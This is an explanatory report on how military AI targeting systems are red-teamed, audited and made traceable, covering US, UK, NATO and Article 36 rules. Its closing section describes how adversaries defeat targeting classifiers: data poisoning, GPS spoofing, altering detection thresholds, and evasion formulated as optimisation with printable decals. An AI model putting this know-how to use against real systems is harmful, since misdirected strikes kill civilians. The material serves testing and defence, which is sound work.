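# Red teaming, vulnerability audits and traceability requirements for military AI systems

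## What do red teaming, vulnerability audits and traceability mean for military AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets in sensor images, rank them, plan strikes and steer weapons. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the examples of basic autonomy that guides drones in Ukraine and Israel's reported use of AI for targeting in Gaza. Mistakes by such software can kill the wrong people, and an enemy has good reason to provoke them.

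In red teaming, a team plays a capable opponent and tries to make a system, its operators or its procedures fail. A vulnerability audit is a systematic inspection of code, models, data, suppliers and configuration for exploitable weaknesses. Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through the inputs, software version, data and human decisions that produced it. Most red teaming and auditing happens before a system is used in war, and traceability matters most after something has gone wrong.

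Much of the public material on these subjects comes from the US Department of Defense, which has also been called the Department of War since September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the newer name as a secondary designation under an executive order. A formal change would require an act of Congress.

### One target, step by step

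For example, a drone's camera might film a tank at the edge of a wood. This is the sensing step. In detection, an analyst or a program notices an object among the trees. Classification then labels the object, for instance as a tank, tractor or ambulance. Ranking places it on a list of targets, ordered perhaps by how dangerous each one is or whether a weapon can reach it. A commander approves or refuses the attack. If the commander approves, a weapon engages the tank. Finally, damage assessment uses another look from the air to determine whether the tank needs a second strike.

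Errors travel down this chain. If the classifier labels a tractor as a tank, the tractor is ranked as a tank, and the officer who approves the strike sees "tank" on the screen. Human control at the approval step therefore depends a good deal on what the software did earlier.

AI can do part of the work at any step. A decision-support system and the two kinds of weapon differ in where they use AI and, above all, in who picks the target.

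| Step | Decision-support system | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Drones, aircraft, satellites | The same, plus the weapon's own seeker | The weapon's own sensors, sometimes with outside data |
| Detection and classification | AI marks and labels objects for staff | AI may find objects and cue them to the operator | Software on the weapon, after activation |
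| Ranking | AI proposes an order | AI may put the selected targets in order | Software applies criteria that people set beforehand |
| Approval | A person decides on the attack | An operator selects the target or the specific group | A person decides to activate the weapon, and software then picks the target |
| Engagement | A separate weapon and its crew | AI may time the shot and guide the last stretch | Software |
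| Damage assessment | AI may compare images from before and after | Usually a task for other systems | Usually a task for other systems |

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as DoD Directive 3000.09, defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

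For a weapon to count as semi-autonomous, an operator may select a group of targets, but it has to be a particular group. A single formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a weapon that looks for any tank of a given model is autonomous. A homing missile that locks on only after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if crews use it in a way that makes it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. The category can thus depend on tactics as much as on hardware. A weapon that selects its own targets remains autonomous even if an operator is watching and can call off the attack.

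A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans, while a person decides on the attack. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reports that the Pentagon regards Maven as its flagship AI software for command and for merging intelligence, and that its use across the US military surged in 2026.

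Engineers often describe these arrangements by the human's role. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) places a human "in the loop" when a system recommends and a person decides, and "on the loop" when a person only supervises and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", the system needs no human input or oversight. The guidebook also distinguishes autonomy from AI, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way to carry out that task. A weapon could be autonomous using only hand-written rules, while a decision-support system that relies heavily on AI may have no control over any weapon.

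### Hand-written code and learned code

For a long time most AI was code that people wrote line by line. A warship's alarm, for example, might be programmed to sound if an object approaches faster than 300 metres per second on a course that will bring it within two kilometres. A tester can read that rule, try values on either side of both limits, and be fairly sure what the program will do with other values. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats such programs as "just software", for which standard software testing methods are enough.

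Nobody has managed to write a rule like that for recognizing a tank from every side, in snow, half under a net. Developers instead collect many images and label each one correctly. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the errors in its output. This is supervised learning, a branch of machine learning. The finished classifier's logic is in its parameters, which come from the examples. If every tank in the training images stood on grass, the model may have partly learned to recognize grass. Reading the code won't reveal this. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and they generally have no plain meaning that a tester could look up.

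The classifier outputs a score, which might be 0.83 for "tank" for the object at the edge of the wood. Testers have to check whether scores match real frequencies, because a score of 0.83 doesn't necessarily mean an 83% chance that the object is a tank. Someone also has to set the threshold, which is the score required before the system reports a detection. The tank appears on the operator's screen if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9, even though the image and the model are the same.

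Some invented numbers show what hangs on that choice. Suppose testers show a classifier 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks.

- At a threshold of 0.5 it flags 120 vehicles, 90 of them tanks. Its recall, the share of real tanks that it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its detections that are right, is 75%.
- At a threshold of 0.8 it flags 75 vehicles, 72 of them tanks. Recall drops to 72% and precision rises to 96%.

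Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 answers that are right, is similar at both thresholds, 96% at one and 96.9% at the other. A contractor who quoted only accuracy would leave out what a commander most needs to know, that the lower threshold puts 30 harmless vehicles on the target list and the higher one puts three.

The mix of vehicles also affects precision. If the same classifier, with the threshold still at 0.8, is used in a district where only 10 vehicles in 1,000 are tanks, it will flag about seven tanks and three other vehicles per 1,000, and precision will fall from 96% to roughly 70%. A test result from one place therefore doesn't simply carry over to another.

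Testers also cannot try every possible input. The number of possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 24,000 digits. Hand-written image software has just as many possible inputs, but a tester who can read its rules can sort them into groups that the program will treat alike. Testers mostly cannot do this with a learned model, because a small change in the input can flip the output. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

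### Accidents and opponents

A classifier may miss a tank because of fog, or because the enemy has painted it with a pattern that prevents the model from recognizing it. The two failures look the same on the operator's screen. Directive 3000.09 covers both in its definition of failure, which includes human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and infiltration of the supply chain. It makes sense for designers to aim to prevent both kinds, since a mistaken strike does the same harm whether the cause was accidental or hostile.

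Testers can estimate how often a system fails by accident in a given environment if they have a large enough sample of realistic cases, but that rate is weak evidence of how the system will perform against an opponent. Suppose one image in 10,000 fools a classifier that looks at 300 images a day. It will fail by chance about once a month. An opponent who has found out which kind of image fools it can produce such images on demand, and one in 10,000 then no longer describes how often the system fails.

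Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the Pentagon's AI office, argue in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that inputs crafted by an adversary to deceive a model call for rigorous red teaming and robustness testing. They give a hypothetical example of how two competent teams could miss the same weakness. Penetration testers, who try to break into software, may look only for familiar weaknesses in applications and never examine how subtly altered input affects the model. A safety board may confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realising that a printed patch or a false sensor feed could send the robot into a dangerous manoeuvre. Each team would pass the system within its own remit, and the weakness would remain. Separate test certificates can therefore provide less assurance together than they seem to.

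### What each method can establish

A red team tests whether a capable opponent can make the system fail. For the tank, the team might drape the vehicle in odd materials, feed false positions into the data link or try to hurry the officer who approves strikes. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if every attack fails, the team has shown only that these testers, with this much time and access, did not find a way in. Access matters a great deal. White-box testers know how engineers designed and built the system, while black-box testers work from its specification.

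Auditors look for weaknesses in a system, whether or not anyone has used them yet. They also check things that no attack on the finished weapon would reach, such as where the training images came from, a software library from an outside supplier, or the list of people who may change the detection threshold. An audit can find a flaw without showing that an enemy could use it in battle, so auditors and red teams often need each other's findings.

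Traceability helps an investigator find out why a system produced a particular result on a particular day. After a strike on a tractor, for example, the investigator would need to recover the image, the score, the threshold, the model version, the data behind that version, and what the approving officer saw and did. A decision record is the stored data from which someone can later reconstruct a single output or engagement.

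The word "traceable" has a looser sense in American policy. It names one of five ethical principles for AI that the Department of Defense adopted in 2020. The principle requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it was made, with "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation. A programme could meet much of this requirement by documenting development well and still keep no record of individual engagements.

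Assurance, the broadest of the terms, means justified confidence that a system will behave as required, together with the evidence for that confidence. Whoever signs for the weapon must decide whether there is enough reason to rely on it for a particular task. Kapusta and colleagues tie that decision to a defined scope and to the absence of unacceptable risk, since no system is free of risk. They set out the reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence. The claim might be that the classifier will label less than a stated share of civilian vehicles as tanks, in one region and with one type of camera. The evidence would be test results, the red team's report and the audit of the training data.

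Such an argument can go out of date. If engineers retrain the model, the enemy changes its camouflage, or the unit moves from desert to forest, evidence that was sound a few months earlier may be of little use in judging the current system. Kapusta and colleagues therefore make continued checking a condition of assurance.

### Kinds of test, and the offices behind them

US defence policy requires three formal kinds of testing, and red teams can contribute to each. Developmental testing takes place during design and development to find faults and check the system against its specifications. In operational testing, independent testers examine the complete system with its users under realistic conditions. Live fire testing examines a system's survivability and lethality against realistic threats.

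The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, and the Under Secretary's staff wrote both 2025 guidebooks. A page for the *DT&E of Software Guidebook* already uses the office's newer name, the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for standards in operational and live fire testing, and issued the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual specifically for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

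The third office is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs Maven and is responsible for issuing guidance on testing AI in weapons. In August 2025 the department moved it under Research and Engineering. It became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change followed a September executive order requiring federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". As Vincent points out, the order does not alter existing regulations or mark a technical milestone, so "SI" in a Pentagon document from late 2026 means the same as "AI" in an older one. The directive, the manual and the two guidebooks all predate the renaming, so they use the name CDAO.

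When the office was renamed, it also got a new website, which lists only its head and principal deputy. Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who was directing the Maven programme when Vincent asked in November 2026.

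## Which rules govern the testing of AI in weapons?

No treaty sets a test that AI in a weapon must pass. The detailed rules are orders that defence ministries give to their own staff and can waive or rewrite. A few statutes and the laws of war take precedence over those orders, but they contain far less about how to test.

The United States has published the most detailed rules. Directive 3000.09 sets out what must happen before an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon enters service. Manual 5000.101, published in 2024, describes how testers should examine a weapon's AI in operational and live fire testing.

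### What Directive 3000.09 demands

Ash Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012, and the department replaced it in January 2023. The directive binds the armed services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. It doesn't bind the companies that build the weapons, so its requirements apply to them only through their contracts.

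Every weapon under the directive must go through verification, validation, and realistic developmental and operational testing. Verification checks that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. These requirements apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, even when a programme uses a faster procurement route.

The Department of Defense requires testers to look for emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody planned, among other things. They must also assess resistance to cyberattack and whether the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the robustness check depends heavily on how well those requirements are written. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data, because an enemy might discover, for example, that a certain paint scheme hides tanks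 from the classifier.

Testing continues after a weapon passes its first operational test. The service that owns it must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing, and check that updates haven't weakened critical safety features. Changes to a weapon's operating states get particular attention. For example, a drone might have separate states for searching, tracking and attacking, with a table of which state can lead to which. If an update let the drone go straight from searching to attacking, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could order a new operational test of the whole system.

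The weapon has to work against adversaries who adapt and take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The services must also design its AI to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing (feeding a system false signals). However, the directive doesn't mention red teams or list the attacks that testers have to try on a model. A programme that tested against jammers and decoys but never against altered images could plausibly argue that it had complied.

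### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) called for testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated. The 2023 version calls for the same measures to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so.

The newer wording is more realistic, because no finite number of tests can guarantee how a learned model will behave, but it is also harder to enforce. The directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient, and leaves the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so somebody has to decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

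The change of verb is weak evidence of a lower standard, because the section on testing in the 2023 version still contains the words "to ensure". The drafters either missed those words or did not intend a lower standard. They tightened the text elsewhere. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its engagements within a period that matched the commander's intentions, and the 2023 version added a geographic area. The new text also brought in the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI. In a line-by-line commentary, CNAS (2023) regards the change from "manned and unmanned platforms" to "armed platforms" as a clarification that the directive does not cover unarmed surveillance drones.

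### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these approvals are in addition to the ordinary weapons review process.

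At the earlier stage, the officials mostly check designs and plans. They verify, for example, that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, that it accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and that there is a plan for testing under realistic conditions. At the later stage, they need results from testers, who must have assessed how the weapon performs when an adversary acts against it and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A monitoring regime must also be in place that can detect changes in the environment, the incoming data and the way units use the weapon.

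Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against equipment;
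- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some jammers.

A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches would normally be exempt, but a drone that searches a valley for any tank of a given model would not. Because the exemptions depend on intended use, the directive calls for guidance under which programmes document why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding.

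An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures become substantially different from those officials reviewed. The directive doesn't define "substantially" for a model that engineers retrain every few weeks.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. Human Rights Watch (2023), a campaigning organisation that has long opposed autonomous weapons, calls this a significant loophole that the department carried over from 2012. The waiver covers only the senior review and its criteria, so it is narrower than that criticism might suggest. Other parts of the directive require testing and a legal review, and those duties remain in force. However, a waiver removes the check by people outside the programme that those duties have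 been properly fulfilled.

It is hard to judge how strict the review is in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department still said little about which weapons the process applies to. According to an article in Lawfare, some leaders in the department mistook the extra review for a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all before the 2023 revision. If that misreading was common, there may have been no reviews partly because nobody proposed weapons that would have needed one.

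The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most for AI, because the directive doesn't apply to a decision-support system that isn't part of a weapon system, however much it influences a strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes treating the chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition in the directive.

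### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered a new version of the 2023 rules on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and requires a review every year from then on. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so some of the 2023 rules may already have changed.

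The memorandum orders "rigorous" testing and security measures for AI across the national security agencies. It defines robustness as keeping up a level of performance even outside intended operating conditions, which is broader than the directive's robustness "according to design requirements". If the drafters adopted the broader definition, testers would have to go beyond the conditions the designers planned for. But the memorandum also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who wants a weapon quickly may well see a second round of senior approval as one of those barriers.

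Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order, linking weak testing to deliberate attack. If a hastily fielded weapon killed an ally's civilians, he argued, the ally might withdraw permission for American forces to use its bases or airspace, so an adversary would have a reason to manipulate the weapon into causing such an incident. If he is right, testers have to worry about an enemy making the weapon fire at the wrong target as well as hiding the right one from it.

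Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours updating the directive's definitions, which have spread into wider public debate, rather than replacing them.

The same memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Those methods go to White House advisers first and will be published only "where appropriate". The rules that testers follow from 2027 could therefore be less visible than the current rules.

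### Manual 5000.101 and the withheld test set

The manual took effect on 9 December 2024. It applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the department buys through its acquisition system, whether or not they are weapons. It therefore covers target-ranking software that the directive does not cover, unless it relies on generative AI or another technique that the manual leaves for later.

Its most concrete demand concerns data. The Department of Defense separates four datasets:

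| Dataset | Purpose | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusts the model's parameters | Yes |
| Validation | Checks learning and tunes the settings of the training process | Yes |
| Test | Measures the finished model's capabilities and limits | Yes, shared with testers |
| Independent test | Judges operational performance | No |

Developers who can see a test tend to fit their model to it, even when they are trying to be honest. They train several versions and keep the one that scores best, though its score is partly due to luck on those particular images. Withholding the test set prevents this as long as testers don't report scores back too often. The manual requires this independent set to share no instance with the other three sets, represent operations realistically and grow over time. It must also include both familiar and unfamiliar cases and allow for false or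 erroneous inputs.

The rule against shared instances still allows nearly identical images in the training and independent sets. A drone that films one tank for ten seconds at 30 frames a second produces 300 images. If 299 go into training and one into the independent set, no instance appears twice, but the model is tested on an image much like those it trained on. The requirement for unfamiliar cases helps if testers gather them from other places, seasons and cameras.

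The programme manager and the testers jointly appoint a trusted agent to keep the sets apart. The testers also need access to the developer's training data, trained parameters and training settings. They are supposed to work with the programme manager to write this access into the contract. If they become involved after the developer has signed, it may have no obligation to provide any of this.

The test strategy must include model cards and data cards. A model card is a short document stating what a model is for, how well it performed in various conditions and what its limits are. A data card does the same for a dataset, including where the data came from and who labelled them. However, the manual's chapter on data management calls for such cards only "as necessary". A programme office that wanted to do less could cite that passage.

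Test plans must also show how often engineers retrain the models and how data and model versions have changed. Testers must document unexpected outcomes. These requirements produce a reasonably good record of development and testing, although the manual doesn't require a log of each engagement.

### Attacks in live fire testing

Live fire testing traditionally meant shooting at a vehicle to see whether its crew would survive. For AI-enabled systems the manual adds "counter-AI techniques" and names four attacks that the tests must include:

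- Data poisoning corrupts the data used to train or test a model.
- Evasion deceives a working system into giving a wrong output.
- Interrogation means sending queries to a system to learn something from its responses.
- Extraction, in the usual language of computer security, means using such queries to copy a model or recover the data behind it.

The manual's glossary defines extraction differently, as using AI techniques to retrieve information or features from data. This is an ordinary use of AI, so a tester who followed the glossary literally might never try to steal the model.

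The manual requires these attacks only in its live fire section. Elsewhere, testers "may" evaluate the model under adversarial attack when they examine it as a separate component. They must, however, test the model inside the complete system and, in doing so, consider the consequences of possible errors and vulnerabilities. The manual also does not specify how long attackers should try, how much they may know about the model or how often an attack may succeed before the system fails the test. Two programmes could therefore both report that they had tested for evasion after doing very different amounts of work.

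For systems on the oversight list of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the director can approve exceptions to the manual.

Under the manual, monitoring should continue after fielding. The programme manager has to state in advance what would trigger new tests. Testers must support automatic alerts and ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. They must also make it possible to detect data drift in good time. Drift means that the inputs gradually diverge from the model's training data, as when a unit moves from summer fields to snow.

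The manual may change because NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to align all relevant policies with the memorandum and then review them every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has amended or withdrawn the manual since December 2024.

### What Congress has enacted

The department's own rules sit on top of two older statutes in Title 10 of the United States Code, both of which the manual cites. Section 4171 prevents a major weapons programme from moving past low-rate production until it has completed operational testing. Section 4172 holds major munitions, and major systems meant to protect their users, at the same stage until they have completed live fire testing. The defense secretary can waive full live fire testing by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. Neither statute was written with AI in mind. Their thresholds suit large programmes better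 than cheap drones, so for many small AI-enabled weapons the department's own orders are the only detailed testing rules.

Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days to produce a department-wide policy on the security of AI and machine learning. The policy has to cover testing, auditing and monitoring, and address threats such as tampering with models, extraction, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and attacks through suppliers. Section 1513 provides for a security framework that will reach contractors through procurement rules.

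Section 1533 required the Pentagon to set up a cross-functional team by June 2026 to develop a common framework for assessing the department's AI models by June 2027. Congress left the content of the framework to the Pentagon, and no provision of the act sets an error rate or a minimum amount of red teaming.

An earlier act, for fiscal 2024, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, so lawmakers may learn of a new version before the public does. Further provisions are pending, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel has approved some of them. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for robust safeguards in the act for fiscal 2027.

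### Britain and NATO

The British counterpart is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. A Joint Service Publication is internal policy, and it binds the ministry's staff and armed forces where it uses the word "must". Like the American directive, JSP 936 applies to companies through contracts. It covers AI across defence, including decision-support software and office tools as well as weapons.

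JSP 936 implements five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Each major defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how it applies them. Teams assess each project's ethical risk, and riskier projects need more senior approval. In the American system, the need for senior approval depends instead on whether a weapon selects its own targets. Under the British policy, a decision-support system could need high-level approval because of the harm it might do, even if a person approves every strike.

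The senior officers reported on their work in 2025. Their report can show which posts and procedures exist, but it is weak evidence about the safety of any particular system because the officers are describing arrangements they are responsible for.

NATO's members agreed on six principles for responsible use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Two directly concern testing. The reliability principle calls for explicit, well-defined uses, with testing and assurance of safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life. The American principle of the same name has similar wording. Under the traceability principle, applications should be understandable and transparent to an appropriate degree, with the help of review methods and procedures. The principles are political commitments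 and don't prescribe a test, and NATO has no power to keep a member's weapon out of service for failing to meet them.

### Article 36 reviews

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the closest thing to an international rule on checking new weapons. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not, although the United States has reviewed the legality of its weapons since the 1970s.

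Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban biological weapons and blinding lasers. They then consider whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. For an ordinary shell, an engineer can answer much of this from the blast radius and the accuracy of the gun. For a weapon that recognises its own targets, the answer depends on how often and where the software makes errors such as mistaking a tractor for a tank, so the lawyer relies on testers to measure them.

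Each state reviews its own weapons. In Britain, military lawyers conduct the reviews. In the United States, lawyers in the armed services do, and the Pentagon's General Counsel is involved when a weapon goes to senior review. The treaty doesn't prescribe a procedure, require red teaming or oblige states to publish the result. Only a minority of the parties are known to have a standing procedure.

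Software that changes after the legal review is a particular problem. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats it as a familiar point that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces do. Suppose that lawyers approve a weapon whose classifier labels four civilian trucks in 1,000 as tanks. Engineers then retrain it to find tanks under camouflage nets. The new version finds more tanks, but it also mislabels 40 trucks in 1,000, because a truck under a tarpaulin looks similar to a tank under a net. The lawyers relied on the old error rate, which no longer holds even though the weapon has the same name and warhead.

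A new legal review for every update would be safest, but it could leave soldiers with an outdated model while an enemy changes its camouflage every week. If lawyers reviewed only the original version, their approval would soon be meaningless. As a workable compromise, they could approve a range, such as any version that stays below a stated error rate on a fixed independent test set and that units use only in a stated region. An update outside the range would go back to the lawyers. This works only if somebody tests every update before release. A weapon that kept learning in the field could leave the range without anyone releasing an update.

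American policy contains part of this solution. The 2023 directive requires a legal review of modifications as well as new purchases, and its criteria for a new senior review include changes in algorithms and environment. It doesn't specify a measurable limit.

### China, Russia and Israel

China has published positions on what states should permit, but no known equivalent of the American testing manual. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it distinguished acceptable from unacceptable systems. One of its criteria for an unacceptable system was self-learning that expands a weapon's functions beyond what people expect. This criterion is relevant to changes after review, but it describes an extreme case and doesn't help much with a classifier that engineers retrain deliberately. It is not publicly known how the Chinese armed forces test such a classifier or whether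 they attack it in tests.

Russia has argued at the same talks that existing law is sufficient and has opposed a new treaty. As a party to Additional Protocol I, it must carry out the same legal review as Britain. In public statements, it affirms human control in general terms but gives no test methods, pass marks or record-keeping rules.

Israel hasn't joined the protocol, but it has told other governments that its lawyers review new weapons. Its military has also said that analysts must independently check the output of its target-finding software. It has not published the error rates it accepts, the tests behind them or the records analysts must keep. For all three countries, the public record doesn't show whether strict rules exist in secret or no rules exist.

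| Rule | Binding or advisory | Adversarial testing required? | Record-keeping required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Binding within the US department; senior review can be waived | Yes, in general terms | Test data after fielding; reasons for exemption from senior review |
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding within the US department; exceptions possible | Yes, four named attacks in live fire testing | Model and data cards, versions, unexpected outcomes |
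| Title 10, sections 4171 and 4172 | Statute, for major programmes | Realistic combat conditions; nothing specific to AI | Test reports |
| Defence act for fiscal 2026 | Statute; the Pentagon writes the details | Policy must cover AI-specific threats and testing | Policy must cover auditing and monitoring |
| JSP 936 | Binding within the UK ministry | Security in general terms | Risk assessments and approvals |
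| NATO principles | Political commitment | Testing of security and robustness, no method given | Traceability in principle |
| Article 36 | Treaty law for parties | No | Not specified |
| Chinese, Russian and Israeli test rules | Not known | Not known | Not known |

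## How can an adversary make a weapon's AI fail?

The four attacks that Manual 5000.101 requires in live fire testing all target the model or its data. But a weapon's AI also depends on a camera, a position fix, a radio link, a software file and usually a person. An enemy who can disrupt one of these may not need to attack the model.

| Point of attack | What the adversary does | Step of the attack disturbed |
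|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plants or alters examples | Detection and classification |
| Model | Presents an input that produces a wrong output, or copies the model to prepare one | Detection and classification, then ranking |
| Sensors | Blinds them or feeds them false light, heat or radar echoes | Sensing |
| Navigation signals | Jams or imitates satellite signals | Sensing and engagement, in the wrong place |
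| Datalinks | Blocks or alters traffic between weapon and crew | Approval and damage assessment |
| Software updates | Replaces the model or changes its settings | Any step that uses software |
| Operators | Swamps or hurries them | Approval |

Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). A crew usually notices jamming because the position fix disappears. Spoofing is worse because the receiver keeps reporting a position, but the wrong one. The system might then classify a vehicle correctly but place it in the wrong village. An autonomous weapon that may only attack inside a set area generally relies on its own position fix to stay there, so spoofing could also defeat the geographic limit that the 2023 directive added.

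Jamming a datalink cuts the operator off from the weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon that has no target yet is then useless, while an autonomous one continues with nobody able to call it off. Russia lost such links on 1 February 2026, when SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite service. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, says this reduced Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range.

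An enemy who can tamper with an update doesn't have to retrain the model. Raising the detection threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would be enough to remove a tank scored between those values, such as one at the edge of a wood, from the operator's screen in every weapon that received the file.

An adversary can also target the system's operators. In a study for the RAND Corporation, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) describe an enemy who uses decoys to produce so many false detections that the staff who check them can't keep up and may eventually have to ignore the software altogether.

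### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Evasion reverses the logic of training. A training program holds the images fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase the error. Let f be the model, x the image, y the correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

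maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changed by more than ε

The limit ε can be so small that a person wouldn't notice the difference, yet large enough to make a model fail. Suppose a simplified model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and adds up the results. Random changes of 2% of full brightness mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.02. If an adversary instead chooses the sign of each change to lower the total, it falls by 2, a hundred times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but the same effect accounts for a good part of their vulnerability to such changes. It is also why a model can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

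An enemy on the ground can't edit the pixels in a drone's camera. Someone who had broken into the network that carries the images could, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, that intruder could also do more destructive things. The realistic version is a printed or painted pattern, and it changes the problem. The pattern may be as garish as the attacker likes, but it covers only part of the scene and has to work in every view the camera might take:

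maximise the average of L(f(t(x, δ)), y) over all the views t

Here t stands for one combination of angle, distance, light and printing error, and t(x, δ) is the resulting image. Researchers call this approach expectation over transformation. It produces a compromise pattern that is much less effective than one fitted to a single image. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured the difference on 24 simulated overhead frames. Patterns fitted to individual frames hid the vehicle in all 24, while a single printable pattern for every vehicle and view hid it in 10.

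Distance removes more of the decal's detail. A decal two metres wide is about 36 pixels across when filmed at 5.6 centimetres per pixel, and about 18 when the same camera is twice as high. The camera averages away any detail smaller than a pixel, and the attack may rely on that detail.

Printers matter less than one might expect. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a colour chart and found that their printer's real colours were about 46% less vivid than the palette that attack software usually assumes. Restricting the pattern to those colours weakened it against some models, but made it stronger against three of the six conventional segmentation models they tried. (A segmentation model labels every pixel, while a detector draws boxes around objects.)

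### Tests with printed patterns

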